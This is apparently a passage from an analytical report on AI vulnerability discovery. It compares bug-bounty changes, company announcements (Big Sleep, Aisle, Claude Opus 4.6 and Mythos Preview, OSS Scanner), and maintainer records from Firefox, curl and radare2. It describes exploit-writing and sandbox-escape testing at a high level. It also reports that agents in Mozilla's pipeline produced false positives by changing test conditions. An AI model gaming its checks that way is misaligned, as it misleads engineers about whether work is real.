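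HackerOne's stated reason for this decision differs from those given for bounties that closed because of worthless AI-written reports, though news coverage often groups them together, as IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?* does. HackerOne's explanation implies that researchers were finding more real flaws than projects could fix, although its statement gives no figures for either. The curl project ended its payments in January, though daniel.haxx.se's *curl security moves again* (2026) confirms that it still accepts reports through HackerOne. The database company Turso ended its bounty in May because a bad report took perhaps a minute to generate and hours to assess. On 1 October, Google stopped taking reports of vulnerabilities in its open-source products and said that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open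 source bug bounty program*.

Other companies changed what they reward. GitHub now gives merchandise instead of money for low-risk vulnerabilities, and Google has shifted some bounties towards flaws that are harder for AI tools to detect. Microsoft (2026) replaced points with bounty amounts in its annual researcher ranking from July. Under a rule like Microsoft's, reports to unpaid programmes would not have counted towards XBOW's rank.

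## Vulnerability finds announced by AI developers and security companies

Companies that build AI systems or sell security products based on them report the largest numbers of vulnerabilities found. These companies choose which software to search, what to count and when to announce it, whereas in a bug bounty the organisation receiving a report decides whether it counts. Their announcements vary a lot in how strong they are as evidence, mainly depending on who checked the finds.

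| Announced | System | Software searched | Finds | Who confirmed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | Big Sleep | SQLite | 1 memory error | SQLite's developers |
| July 2025 | Big Sleep | SQLite | 1 memory error, severity 7.2 out of 10 | SQLite's developers |
| October 2025 | Aisle's analyser | OpenSSL | 3 CVEs | OpenSSL |
| January 2026 | Aisle's analyser | OpenSSL | 12 CVEs: 1 High, 1 Moderate, 10 Low | OpenSSL |
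| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Open-source projects | More than 500, all "high-severity" | Anthropic's staff and outside researchers |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Firefox | 22, including 14 of high severity | Mozilla |
| April 2026 | Aisle's analyser | OpenSSL | 5 CVEs | OpenSSL |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Operating systems, browsers and other software | "Thousands" of high or critical severity | Anthropic's contractors, for the 198 reports reviewed by then |
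| October 2026 | Early version of Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 48 open-source projects | 85 new and valid, out of 97 assessed | Penetration testers |

These finds can't be added up because the rows count different things. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives severity ratings that Mozilla assigned, whereas Anthropic itself judged the severity of the 500 finds announced a month earlier. Even one campaign can produce more than one total. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6, and Carlini and colleagues say that all were real, but apparently only 22 were vulnerabilities.

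CVEs are a more standard unit, though they don't correspond one-to-one with flaws. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) lists at least four findings with two CVEs each, while six of Aisle's findings in OpenSSL never received a CVE because the developers fixed the code before releasing it.

### How much direction the agents needed

Big Sleep found its first SQLite bug through a search that people had carefully prepared. In 2024, the team at Google Project Zero thought language models were better suited to searching for variants of past bugs than to open-ended vulnerability hunting, because a past bug gives the model a concrete theory to start from. The researchers collected recent changes to SQLite and removed the trivial ones. They gave the agent a change and the developer's note on it, and asked for related problems that the change might not have fixed. They chose SQLite because Team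 Atlanta's system had found a less serious bug there in the AI Cyber Challenge semifinal.

The successful run, on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model, found the bug indirectly. The agent flagged the code affected by the change as possibly vulnerable and tried to adapt one of the project's tests, but the test needed a missing component. It looked for a substitute among SQLite's built-in features, and its new test eventually crashed a different function from the one it had been investigating. Its explanation was vague until the crash and much more accurate afterwards. The find is still real, since human researchers often find bugs this way too, but the detour makes it hard to tell how often the same method would work again.

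The next Big Sleep find covered here, unlike the 2024 bug, affected software already in use. Google revealed in July 2025 that the agent had identified a memory corruption flaw in every SQLite version before 3.50.2, according to The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025). Two bugs in one program, about nine months apart, are too few to show whether Big Sleep was finding flaws faster.

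By February 2026, developers were giving models much less direction. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic put Opus 4.6 in a virtual machine with the latest version of an open-source project and ordinary tools such as debuggers and fuzzers. They gave it no special instructions for using the tools and no scaffold designed for finding vulnerabilities.

One target was Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files. Opus 4.6 first tried fuzzing and then read the code, without finding much. It then found an earlier security fix in the project's version history and looked for other places that called the same function without the new protection. One of them was vulnerable, and the model wrote a file that crashed the program. Google's researchers had set up the same kind of variant search by hand in 2024, but Opus 4.6 chose the method itself after two others had failed.

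Carlini and colleagues essentially asked Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability in the program, although their scaffold also assigned each agent a file. The comparison is informal because Anthropic chose to publish the Ghostscript success and the models came from different companies. Still, the drop in preparation helps explain the growing totals, because researchers can search many more projects when they don't have to prepare a starting point for every run.

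### Aisle's share of OpenSSL's vulnerabilities

OpenSSL publicly lists the vulnerabilities it fixes and names the people who found them, so Aisle's share of all the vulnerabilities disclosed in the same releases can be calculated. Most announcements don't include enough information to calculate such a share.

| OpenSSL release | Vulnerabilities disclosed | Found by Aisle |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 4 | 3 |
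| January 2026 | 12 | 12 |
| April 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 23 | 20 (87%) |

The first row comes from Fort's *AISLE Discovers Three of the Four OpenSSL Vulnerabilities of 2025* (2025), and the last release comes from Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) quotes another count, in which Aisle found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities with 2025 CVE numbers (93%). That count includes ten of the January vulnerabilities and excludes the two with 2026 numbers.

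OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits the vulnerability rated Moderate in January to two researchers from Aisle and one from another company, Metadust. Anthropic independently found one of Aisle's five April vulnerabilities. Such overlaps show that more than one searcher could find a given bug.

The 87% share counts only disclosed vulnerabilities, so it doesn't measure how many of all the vulnerabilities in OpenSSL Aisle has found. A company that searches one project harder than anyone else will usually find most of what is reported there, even with ordinary methods. A search can also miss many flaws. Aisle began looking in August 2025, and the releases after its first three finds contained 17 more, though its analyser may have improved in the meantime or later searches may have covered different code. Most of these flaws were not newly introduced, and some of the January ones dated back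 to 1998.

Only one of the twelve January vulnerabilities was High severity, an overflow that might let an attacker run code under certain conditions. Several of the ten Low severity ones could crash a program, and others weakened encryption or used up memory. OpenSSL's developers confirmed all twelve, which is stronger evidence than a company's own count. On Aisle's page, OpenSSL's chief technical officer, Tomáš Mráz, praised the quality of the reports.

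Aisle calls its analyser autonomous, but people worked on its findings after the search. In AI Magazine's *AISLE Researchers Identify 12 New Security Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL Using AI-Driven Discovery*, the company says that AI discovered all twelve vulnerabilities and its research team validated them. OpenSSL's developers then checked the findings and worked on the fixes, adopting Aisle's fixes directly for five of the twelve.

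### Why earlier testing missed these bugs

Companies often highlight the age of their best finds. The OpenBSD flaw was 27 years old, the FreeBSD flaw 17 and the FFmpeg flaw 16. A bug's age shows how long it went unreported, but not whether it was hard to see or few people had looked at the code. The age can also depend on the starting date. Anthropic counts the FFmpeg flaw's age from 2010, when developers reorganised the code and turned a harmless mistake from 2003 into a flaw.

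Surviving years of fuzzing says more about a bug, provided that the fuzzing covered the faulty code. The published examples differ on this point:

| Software | Found with | Why fuzzing had missed the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite, 2024 | Big Sleep | One fuzz target left out the affected feature, and another contained an older version of the code |
| OpenSC, which reads smart cards | Claude Opus 4.6 | An input had to meet many conditions to reach the faulty line, so fuzzers rarely ran it |
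| CGIF, a library for GIF images | Claude Opus 4.6 | The flaw needed a specific sequence of operations, which fuzzers are unlikely to produce |
| FFmpeg | Claude Mythos Preview | Fuzzers ran the line repeatedly, but without the extremely unusual video frame that triggers the flaw |

Part of the AI systems' advantage in SQLite and OpenSC came from examining code that fuzzers had rarely or never tested. Fuzzers with better targets might have found some of these bugs, though Google tried to rediscover the SQLite bug with a suitable target and failed.

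The FFmpeg flaw is better evidence that a model can do something different from fuzzing. Shi and colleagues note in their summary of Anthropic's result that automated tools had run the faulty line more than five million times without flagging it. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues argue that even tests covering every line and branch could have missed the flaw in CGIF. Opus 4.6 had to work out how the image format's compression method behaves in a rare case and then construct an image that produced that case.

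The OpenBSD flaw combined a missing check that normally did no harm with an error in a code path that seemed impossible to reach. An integer overflow made that path reachable. A reviewer who considered each error separately could reasonably have dismissed both.

But not every showcase bug required such long reasoning. The small models in Aisle's test recognised the FreeBSD flaw when given the right function, so the hard part was probably finding that function in an entire operating system.

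OSS-Fuzz found every vulnerability in CyberGym, so a system could solve every task in the benchmark without demonstrating that it can find bugs that fuzzers miss. Finds such as those in CGIF and FFmpeg are evidence of this ability, which CyberGym barely tests, but they are too few to measure it.

The types of flaw differ too. Anthropic's dashboard listed about 95 public CVE records on 2 November 2026, and more than a quarter were not memory errors. These included ways to bypass a login, forge a signature or inject commands into a database, which don't necessarily cause a crash. In April, Carlini and colleagues had concentrated on memory errors, partly because sanitizers make them easy to verify and partly because the team knew them best. The mix of published flaws therefore reflects Anthropic's choices as well as what its models can find.

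The three long-hidden bugs differ in severity. The oldest, in OpenBSD, lets an attacker crash a machine but not take it over. Anthropic considers the FFmpeg flaw difficult to turn into a working attack and doesn't rate it as critical. The FreeBSD flaw was much more serious because it gave a remote attacker full control of a server without a password. Mythos Preview wrote the exploit for it without help.

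The February total covers the same range. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) describes some vulnerabilities that could crash a system and others that could corrupt memory, all announced as "high-severity".

### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced more than 500 finds in February 2026 and thousands in April. That increase doesn't measure how much better Mythos Preview was than Opus 4.6, because the announcements don't give the number of projects and runs behind each total. Anthropic also published results for both models on the same tests, which are more useful:

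| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym score | 66.6% | 83.1% | 1.2 (2.5 in odds) |
| Crashes at the two lowest severity levels, from about 7,000 entry points | about 250 to 275 | 595 | 2.2 to 2.4 |
| Targets where the model took full control of the program, same runs | 0 | 10 | – |
| Working exploits for known Firefox bugs | 2 | 181 | about 90 |

Of the tests in these announcements, the crash test comes closest to the controlled comparison described earlier, because both models searched the same set of roughly a thousand open-source projects under the same conditions. The number of crashes in these projects grew by about the same factor as the odds of solving a task in the CyberGym benchmark.

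However, some of the crashes may share a cause or pose no security risk. Anthropic ran the test itself and chose the severity scale. The ten cases of full control were on fully patched software, so they weren't reproductions of bugs the projects had already fixed.

Models improved far more at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them. When Anthropic repeated its Firefox exploit experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced working exploits 181 times and came close another 29 times, while Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice. The 181 successes may include several exploits for the same bug. Carlini and colleagues also don't state how many attempts Mythos Preview made, so the 90-fold increase is very approximate. The gain between the same models on ExploitGym was smaller, though still about tenfold.

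Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview specifically for these skills, and they attribute the gains to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. They say they turned to zero-days partly because the model had nearly exhausted their existing benchmarks and partly to avoid contamination.

### Who checks the finds

In Anthropic's Opus 4.6 campaign, sanitizers and crash monitoring confirmed memory errors, and the model then reviewed its own findings critically, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. Anthropic's researchers validated the first vulnerabilities and wrote the patches by hand. As the number of finds grew, the company brought in outside researchers to help.

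When Anthropic announced the 500 finds, it had only begun to report them to the projects. People working for or with Anthropic had accepted the flaws as real and serious, but the projects had not yet confirmed them all.

By April, security contractors hired by Anthropic had reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's vulnerability reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Anthropic calculated that, if the remaining findings were similar, it would have more than a thousand critical vulnerabilities and thousands of high-severity ones. However, Anthropic sent the most severe findings for review first, so agreement on the clearest cases may not carry over to the rest. The projects' maintainers might also rate the same flaws differently.

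Most of the April finds were still unpatched, so Anthropic couldn't publish details for others to check. Instead, it published a cryptographic hash for some of them. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and changing even one character of the document produces a different code. Once a project fixes the flaw, Anthropic can release the document and anyone can recalculate the hash. A match proves that Anthropic had the document when it published the hash, but someone still has to examine the flaw to determine whether it is real and how serious it is.

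In October 2026, Anthropic dropped human review entirely for projects that agree to go without it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, a free service the company set up because human checking had become a bottleneck. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* reports that OSS-Fuzz inspired the service and that OSS Scanner's models include Claude Mythos.

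Core maintainers apply through the scanner's GitHub page. Anthropic assesses each application and favours established projects that matter to infrastructure or users' security. Maintainers can specify which inputs an attacker might control, how to rate severity and what kind of patch they want. This guidance addresses a common problem with automated reports, which may describe behaviour the project never intended to protect against.

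After the first scan, the project receives a set of reports by email. Each explains a suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, with a proposed fix if there is one. Later scans look for newly introduced flaws and ones that earlier scans missed. The maintainers check the reports and can pause them or leave the service.

Reports from Anthropic's security scanner that no human has validated don't start the usual 90-day countdown to publication. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), the countdown may begin later if Anthropic validates a finding and informs the maintainers. A flaw the scanner finds could therefore take much longer to reach public records than one reported conventionally, or never appear there if the maintainers fix it without announcing it.

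Before the launch, penetration testers assessed 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. The false positive rate was therefore about 1%, although with a sample of this size the true rate could be as high as about 6%. The test did not cover lower-severity findings, and Anthropic warns that the scanner can overstate severity or misunderstand a project's security assumptions.

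Early reactions from maintainers support the claim that report quality has improved. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Help Net Security that AI reports from about 18 months earlier were "appalling", while those from Anthropic, including the raw model output, were as good as human reports and sometimes better. In its launch post, Anthropic connects this change to the rise in CyberGym scores from under 20% to over 85%. The timing fits, but CyberGym doesn't measure the quality Arapov described. It doesn't penalize agents for confidently reporting flaws that don't exist, which was much of what had annoyed maintainers.

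OpenAI announced a security agent called Aardvark in October 2025 and later gave some projects access to its Daybreak programme. One of them was radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs. Its maintainer, pancake (2026), writes in *Myths in R2Land* that he had fixed all the bugs found through Daybreak earlier in the year, yet OSS Scanner then sent him 372 reports in which he spotted no false positives. The scanner may have been better, but it also ran months later, with newer models and a detailed prompt he had prepared with another AI system, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

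### Choice of targets and commercial interests

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, some with outside review and some without. That total depends on Anthropic's budget and choice of projects as well as the ability of its models.

Searching software that another company has already searched gives some idea of what the earlier search missed. In August 2026, months after Anthropic published its FFmpeg results, Aisle announced 21 security issues in the same library, including six new CVEs. Later that month, it announced six high and critical CVEs in FFmpeg, one of them for a 19-year-old flaw, older than the bug Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The two announcements may overlap, so the total could be fewer than twelve CVEs.

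Both companies have products to sell. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) reports that the company added Mythos 5 to its paid Claude Security product in August 2026, and announces a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. On the page about its OpenSSL find, Aisle invites readers to try its system on their own code. Confirmed vulnerabilities are real whatever the company's commercial interest, but that interest gives it a reason to publicise its most impressive finds and say little about searches that found nothing.

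In September 2026, Aisle announced that it had found six CVEs in curl "After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero". Ranking the three companies' systems would require knowing how long each had searched, which version of the code it had examined and which bugs had already been found and fixed.

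## What Firefox, curl and other projects recorded

Software maintainers receive mistaken and trivial reports as well as the finds that companies announce, and they decide which ones deserve a fix. Their records are a useful check on the announcements, but not a completely independent one, because Mozilla worked with Anthropic and got early access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic helped provide curl's first Mythos scan. Anthropic's models led to 271 fixes in one Firefox release, 372 reports to the small radare2 project, and one accepted vulnerability in that first curl scan. Much of this variation comes from how people searched and what each project counted as a vulnerability.

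### Firefox's 423 fixes in one month

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports how many security bugs Firefox releases fixed each month. The number was roughly 20 to 30 throughout 2025, rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, and reached 423 in April.

| Source of the find | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
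| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in Mozilla's pipeline | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods within Mozilla | about 37 |
| Reports from outside | 41 |

The three middle figures are estimates, because Mozilla says only that the remaining 111 bugs split roughly into thirds. On those estimates, AI models account for about 345 of the fixes (82%), not counting any outside reporters who used AI. The other 78 or so are still about three times the number of fixes in a normal month in 2025. Mozilla had also noticed a significant rise in outside reports.

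These figures are counts of fixes by release date, so they don't show when anyone found the bugs. Mozilla shipped the 271 fixes together, which makes the April increase look more sudden than the search was. The total also depends on how many people can write patches, and more than 100 people contributed code to this effort.

Public CVE records don't show most of the increase, because Mozilla often gives a single CVE to a group of bugs that it finds internally. Three CVEs in Firefox 150 cover a total of 316 bugs.

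Of the 271 bugs, Mozilla rated 180 High, 80 Moderate and 11 Low. A High rating means that ordinary activity, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the bug. Mozilla gives this rating to certain kinds of memory error that a sanitizer reports. It assumes that an attacker could exploit any of them with enough effort, and generally doesn't build an exploit to check. Even if a bug is exploitable, an attacker would usually have to combine several bugs to get through Firefox's defences.

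Opus 4.6 had earlier found 14 High severity bugs. Ben Asher and colleagues describe those as almost a fifth of all the high-severity vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox in 2025, which implies slightly over 70 fixes that year. If the counts use the same unit, Mythos Preview's 180 equal about two and a half years of fixes at the 2025 rate.

### How Mozilla's pipeline works

Mozilla's earliest experiments used models such as GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5 to look for flaws in risky code, but produced too many false positives to be practical at scale.

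Anthropic's later work on Firefox grew out of its benchmark tests. According to CyberInsider's *claude ai finds 22 firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks of testing*, Anthropic wanted a more realistic test than CyberGym, so it assembled a set of old Firefox CVEs. Opus 4.6 reproduced many of them, but the researchers worried that some had been in its training data, so they asked it to look for new ones. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* says the resulting reports came with tests that its engineers could run. Mozilla confirmed the first bug, asked for more, and then had over 100 to sort out. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead told Axios, in *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), that the company had mobilised much as it would for a security incident.

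After fixing the first bugs, Mozilla built its own scaffold on top of its existing fuzzing systems. In small initial runs, Opus 4.6 looked for ways out of the browser's sandbox while engineers watched and adjusted the instructions. Once this worked, Mozilla ran many agents in parallel on temporary virtual machines, each assigned to one file. In the basic instruction, Mozilla tells the agent that this part of the code contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. The agent can run its test and try again based on the result. Its findings are then checked for duplicates before engineers triage them and prepare fixes.

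Telling the model that a bug exists works in Mozilla's Firefox pipeline because the agent has to make a sanitizer report a memory error. If no report appears, the agent is told to keep working, as Grinstead explains in Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*. The prompt may still lead the model to invent a memory bug, but this only uses some computing time, and the bug never reaches an engineer.

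Mozilla saw fewer than 15 false positives in total. Most came from agents changing the test conditions, for example by turning on a setting meant only for testing. Mozilla then changed the scaffold to prevent similar cases. Relative to the 271 bugs fixed in Firefox 150, the false positive rate was about 5% at most. The rate could be much higher for logic flaws, which a sanitizer can't confirm.

Firefox displays web pages in a restricted process, or sandbox, separate from a parent process with more privileges. When testing for sandbox escapes, the agent may assume that an attacker already controls the restricted process, and may alter Firefox's code there to imitate the attacker, but it may not alter the parent process. A successful test therefore demonstrates only the second half of an attack, and a real attacker would still need another bug to take control of the restricted process. Mozilla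 values sandbox escape bugs because fuzzers rarely find them.

The logs also recorded failed attempts. In earlier years, outside researchers had escaped the sandbox through "prototype pollution", which means tampering with the shared templates that JavaScript objects inherit from. Mozilla then froze those templates by default in the parent process instead of repairing each case separately. The agents tried this route many times and the change stopped them, which a list of vulnerabilities found would not have shown.

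### A better model, a better scaffold and more searching

*Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's comparison of the 22 vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 found for Firefox 148 with the 271 that Mythos Preview found for Firefox 150. This is a twelvefold increase in about two months, but the model wasn't the only change. Anthropic ran the first search over two weeks, and Mozilla had built its pipeline before the second.

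Mozilla found more unknown vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6 once Mozilla had its own scaffold, so 22 was not the model's limit. Changing the model then helped too, and Mozilla says each model upgrade makes the whole pipeline better at finding, proving and explaining bugs. Mythos Preview found about eight times as many of the bugs fixed in April as all the other models in the pipeline combined. This was not a controlled comparison, and the models used earlier had the first chance to find the easy bugs.

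In Anthropic's crash test, which held the scaffold and the number of runs constant, Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many low-severity crashes as Opus 4.6. If the same factor applied to Firefox vulnerabilities, the model would account for a little over a factor of two in the twelvefold increase, and the new scaffold and extra searching would account for the remaining factor of roughly five. This is only a guess, and a stronger model may also make better use of a good scaffold, in which case the effects of the model and the scaffold can't be cleanly separated.

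The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla's statement that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs, though people could not have matched the pace. The same article reports the view of Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can finally find them all. Two weeks after the announcement, Mozilla wrote more cautiously that it had not found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. If the same amount of searching began to find fewer bugs, that would be evidence for Holley's view. A fall in monthly fixes might not be, because Mozilla plans to scan new code as developers add it, and a bug caught then would never reach a release.

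### curl's junk reports and the end of its bounty

curl is much smaller, with 176,000 lines of C code, and runs in phones, cars, televisions and games consoles. Daniel Stenberg founded the project and still leads it. During 2025, people sent its bug bounty a growing number of AI-written reports that looked plausible but were wrong. By early 2026 there were so many that the project closed the bounty altogether, with effect from 1 February.

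After trying to take reports through GitHub, curl returned to HackerOne in March, without the payments. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk reports had stopped being a problem by then. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the project was confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024. A month later, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that the volume was four to five times that of 2024, or more than one report a day. Since a similar share was confirmed, the number of real vulnerabilities must also have risen about four- or fivefold.

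Ending the payments probably discouraged some people from sending in guesses, but the models were improving at the same time. Stenberg asked on social media whether other projects had noticed the change in report quality, and people from more than 25 said they had, including the Linux kernel, Git, Python and Firefox, which still had a bounty. The poll was informal and produced no figures, so for the kernel it indicates only the direction of change. It suggests that better tools improved the reports more than the end of curl's bounty did.

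Some AI-assisted reports were good even when junk reports were at their worst. *A new breed of analyzers* (Stenberg, 2025) dates the first good one to 11 August 2025, when Google's Big Sleep team reported a vulnerability that later received a CVE. In September, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with an AI code analyser called ZeroPath, and the project made about 50 fixes as a result. Further lists from Rogers and from Stanislav Fort of Aisle brought the total to over 400 suspected issues.

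curl's developers were surprised, because they already fixed every warning from a whole range of conventional analysers. Those tools generally need a built copy of the program, and people can build curl in countless ways, with different supporting libraries and operating systems. Nobody can analyse every combination. The AI tools read all the source code without building it, so they reached parts that other analysers had hardly touched. They could also compare the code with its own comments and with the rules of the network protocols it implements. One tool noticed that curl's code for Telnet, an old remote-login protocol, broke the protocol's rules. Another find was a memory leak that had been in plain sight for over a decade.

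By May 2026, tools from Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI had prompted 200 to 300 fixes to curl over eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of the findings became CVEs, so about one fix in twenty addressed a confirmed vulnerability. Stenberg had called the new tools an evolution rather than a revolution, partly because curl normally gets several hundred bug fixes per release.

### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, one accepted

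The Mythos scan came later. Stenberg had been promised access to the model, but after some delay he accepted someone else's offer to run it and send him the report. The report arrived on 6 May 2026 and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities".

The curl team spent several hours reviewing the report's five claimed vulnerabilities and accepted one, which it rated Low severity. Three were false positives that described behaviour already covered in curl's documentation, and the team classed the fifth as an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty bugs that it did not present as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false positives.

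In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) concluded that the hype around Mythos had been "primarily marketing". He saw no sign that it found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools had, although he acknowledged that it might be slightly better and that curl was only one project. But he also called AI-powered analysers significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional ones, and warned that projects that didn't use them were leaving those flaws for attackers.

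A low yield can mean that few vulnerabilities were left or that the search missed most of them. If a program has *N* vulnerabilities and a search has an average chance *q* of finding each one, then

expected finds = *N* × *q*

The next curl release helps to tell these explanations apart, because it showed that curl had not run out of vulnerabilities even after months of AI scanning. On 24 June, curl fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities, 4 rated Medium and 14 Low. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* says they came out of a community effort after the Mythos find, and one had been in the code for 25 years. If all 18 were there when Mythos scanned the code, the scan found about 6% of an incomplete group.

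The single scan of curl doesn't show that Mythos Preview is a weak model, because it was a small effort compared with Mozilla's many runs. Another short search of curl did no better. *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a Trail of Bits engineer who spent a week on the code, presumably with OpenAI's models, and reported 22 issues, of which the project had accepted one as a vulnerability. The larger total in June came from many people searching. Stenberg may have encouraged them by telling the Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen that people would now want to prove him wrong by running even more AI on curl.

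In the Mythos scan of curl, the model's subagents read the files, and the main session checked each suspected flaw by rereading the source. Mozilla's pipeline instead required the agent to make the program fail. Three of the five curl claims were wrong because the documentation permits the behaviour they reported. Rereading the source can catch a misunderstood line of code, but it may not reveal this kind of error.

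Stenberg's verdict also looks harsher in light of a later bug report. On 15 September, Anthropic's Luna Tong used the company's OSS Scanner to report a use-after-free in curl that might let a malicious server run code on a computer uploading data to it. The curl team thought a crash much more likely than code execution, but it rated the flaw High, only the third such rating since 2021, and brought the next release forward by two weeks. The scanner was a different system from the one used in May, so the find is better evidence about Anthropic's later tools than about the May scan.

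### The same scanner on curl and radare2

curl and radare2 both joined the OSS Scanner programme in the autumn, so their results come from the same service within a few weeks of each other. The totals look very different until code size is taken into account:

| | curl | radare2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported | 45 | 372 |
| Lines of code | about 176,000 | over 1 million |
| Reports per 1,000 lines | about 0.26 | at most 0.37 |

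radare2 received eight times as many reports, but at most about one and a half times as many per line. The projects may count lines differently, and curl's figure is from May. Still, size explains most of the gap.

The maintainers' verdicts seem to differ even more. While pancake had spotted no false positives, Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the curl team accepted only 5 of its 45 reports as vulnerabilities, all rated Low. The team classed 36 as ordinary bugs and 3 as not bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

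But the two projects were judging different things. A report can describe a real, reproducible fault that isn't a security risk, and 41 of the 45 curl reports (91%) identified a real problem. Counting all real problems, curl's result is fairly close to radare2's. The curl project had also raised its requirements for a Low rating, because AI tools kept finding combinations of options that nobody was likely to use. Stenberg complained that the scanner too readily labels bugs as vulnerabilities.

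Earlier scanning, including the search with OpenAI's tools, had left many bugs in radare2. The project is a hobby that pancake maintains largely alone, but it had also been through years of fuzzing and code analysis. He fixed about 200 of the newly found bugs in four days, with help from AI coding agents and paid time from his employer.

The scanner's proposed patches often needed more work. Some removed the symptom but not the cause, and others overlooked a design decision or left the same mistake in nearby code. Looking for mistakes similar to the one in a report could uncover four more bugs. By mid-November, the 372 reports had grown to around 1,500 findings, although these include duplicates and problems that would require a broader redesign.

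### Earlier scrutiny and types of bug

AI agents found hundreds of bugs in Firefox despite more than two decades of conventional testing. Earlier scans by other AI tools might reduce what a new one finds more than conventional testing does, since AI tools search in similar ways. Stenberg thinks such scans partly explain the short Mythos report, because the first AI tools to scan curl had more bugs to find, and easier ones. The drop from over 400 suspected issues in the autumn of 2025 to about 25 from Mythos fits this, although Mythos also seems to have reported only high-confidence findings. The June release and radare2's 372 reports show that an earlier AI search can still leave a lot to find.

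Bug type probably explains more of the contrast between Firefox and the May scan of curl. Many of the Firefox examples are memory errors that appear when distant parts of the browser interact in an unusual order, and a sanitizer can confirm them. The Mythos report found no memory-safety vulnerabilities in curl. It attributed this to the project's testing and defensive coding, such as fixed limits on buffer sizes and on the numbers the program accepts. Those limits prevent whole classes of bug, much as Mozilla's frozen templates did.

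Other curl vulnerabilities cause no crash. The project fixed one in June that let a website set a cookie for a wider group of sites than it should have, if the address ended in an extra dot. The program kept running normally, so a sanitizer would not have detected the bug. Finding it required knowing the rule for cookies and noticing that curl broke it.

Changes in how curl handles reports will make its later figures hard to compare with these. The maintainers took July off from vulnerability reports, so almost none arrived that month, and researchers may have saved some for August. Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report Low and Medium severity flaws in public, where anybody can help assess them. The standard for a Low rating is also stricter, so the same flaw might count as a vulnerability in one release and as an ordinary bug in the next.

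## How publicised finds are selected

A benchmark score counts every task the agent failed, but announcements of real vulnerabilities usually leave out the searches that found nothing. Readers of those announcements therefore don't know how many attempts it took to find the reported vulnerabilities.

### Ten finds from 1,000 projects

Suppose an agent searches 1,000 projects and has a 1% chance of finding a serious vulnerability in each. On average, it will find ten, which would make the news if the software were widely used. On a benchmark made up of the same projects, it would score 1%, and few people would notice. An agent that succeeded on half of 20 projects would also have ten finds to announce, although its success rate is fifty times higher.

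In a search this wide, the 1% agent has about a 97% chance of making at least five finds, and its developer can then describe the most impressive one in detail. The finds are still real, and if searching each program costs a few dollars, a 1% success rate may be good value. But the owner of another program can learn very little from the announcement about whether the agent would find a flaw in theirs.

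Selection also happens between companies. If 20 companies each run this agent on 100 projects, about 13 will find something, and the other seven will have nothing to announce. Those 13 will average about 1.6 finds per 100 projects. Someone who pooled their announcements would overestimate the agent's success rate by more than half, even if every company described its search fully and honestly.

Announcements often lack the numbers needed to correct for this selection. When Microsoft credited MDASH with helping to find 16 Windows vulnerabilities, it did not publish a false positive rate for that search or the number of candidates the 16 came from, as iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* pointed out.

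### Project Glasswing's two totals

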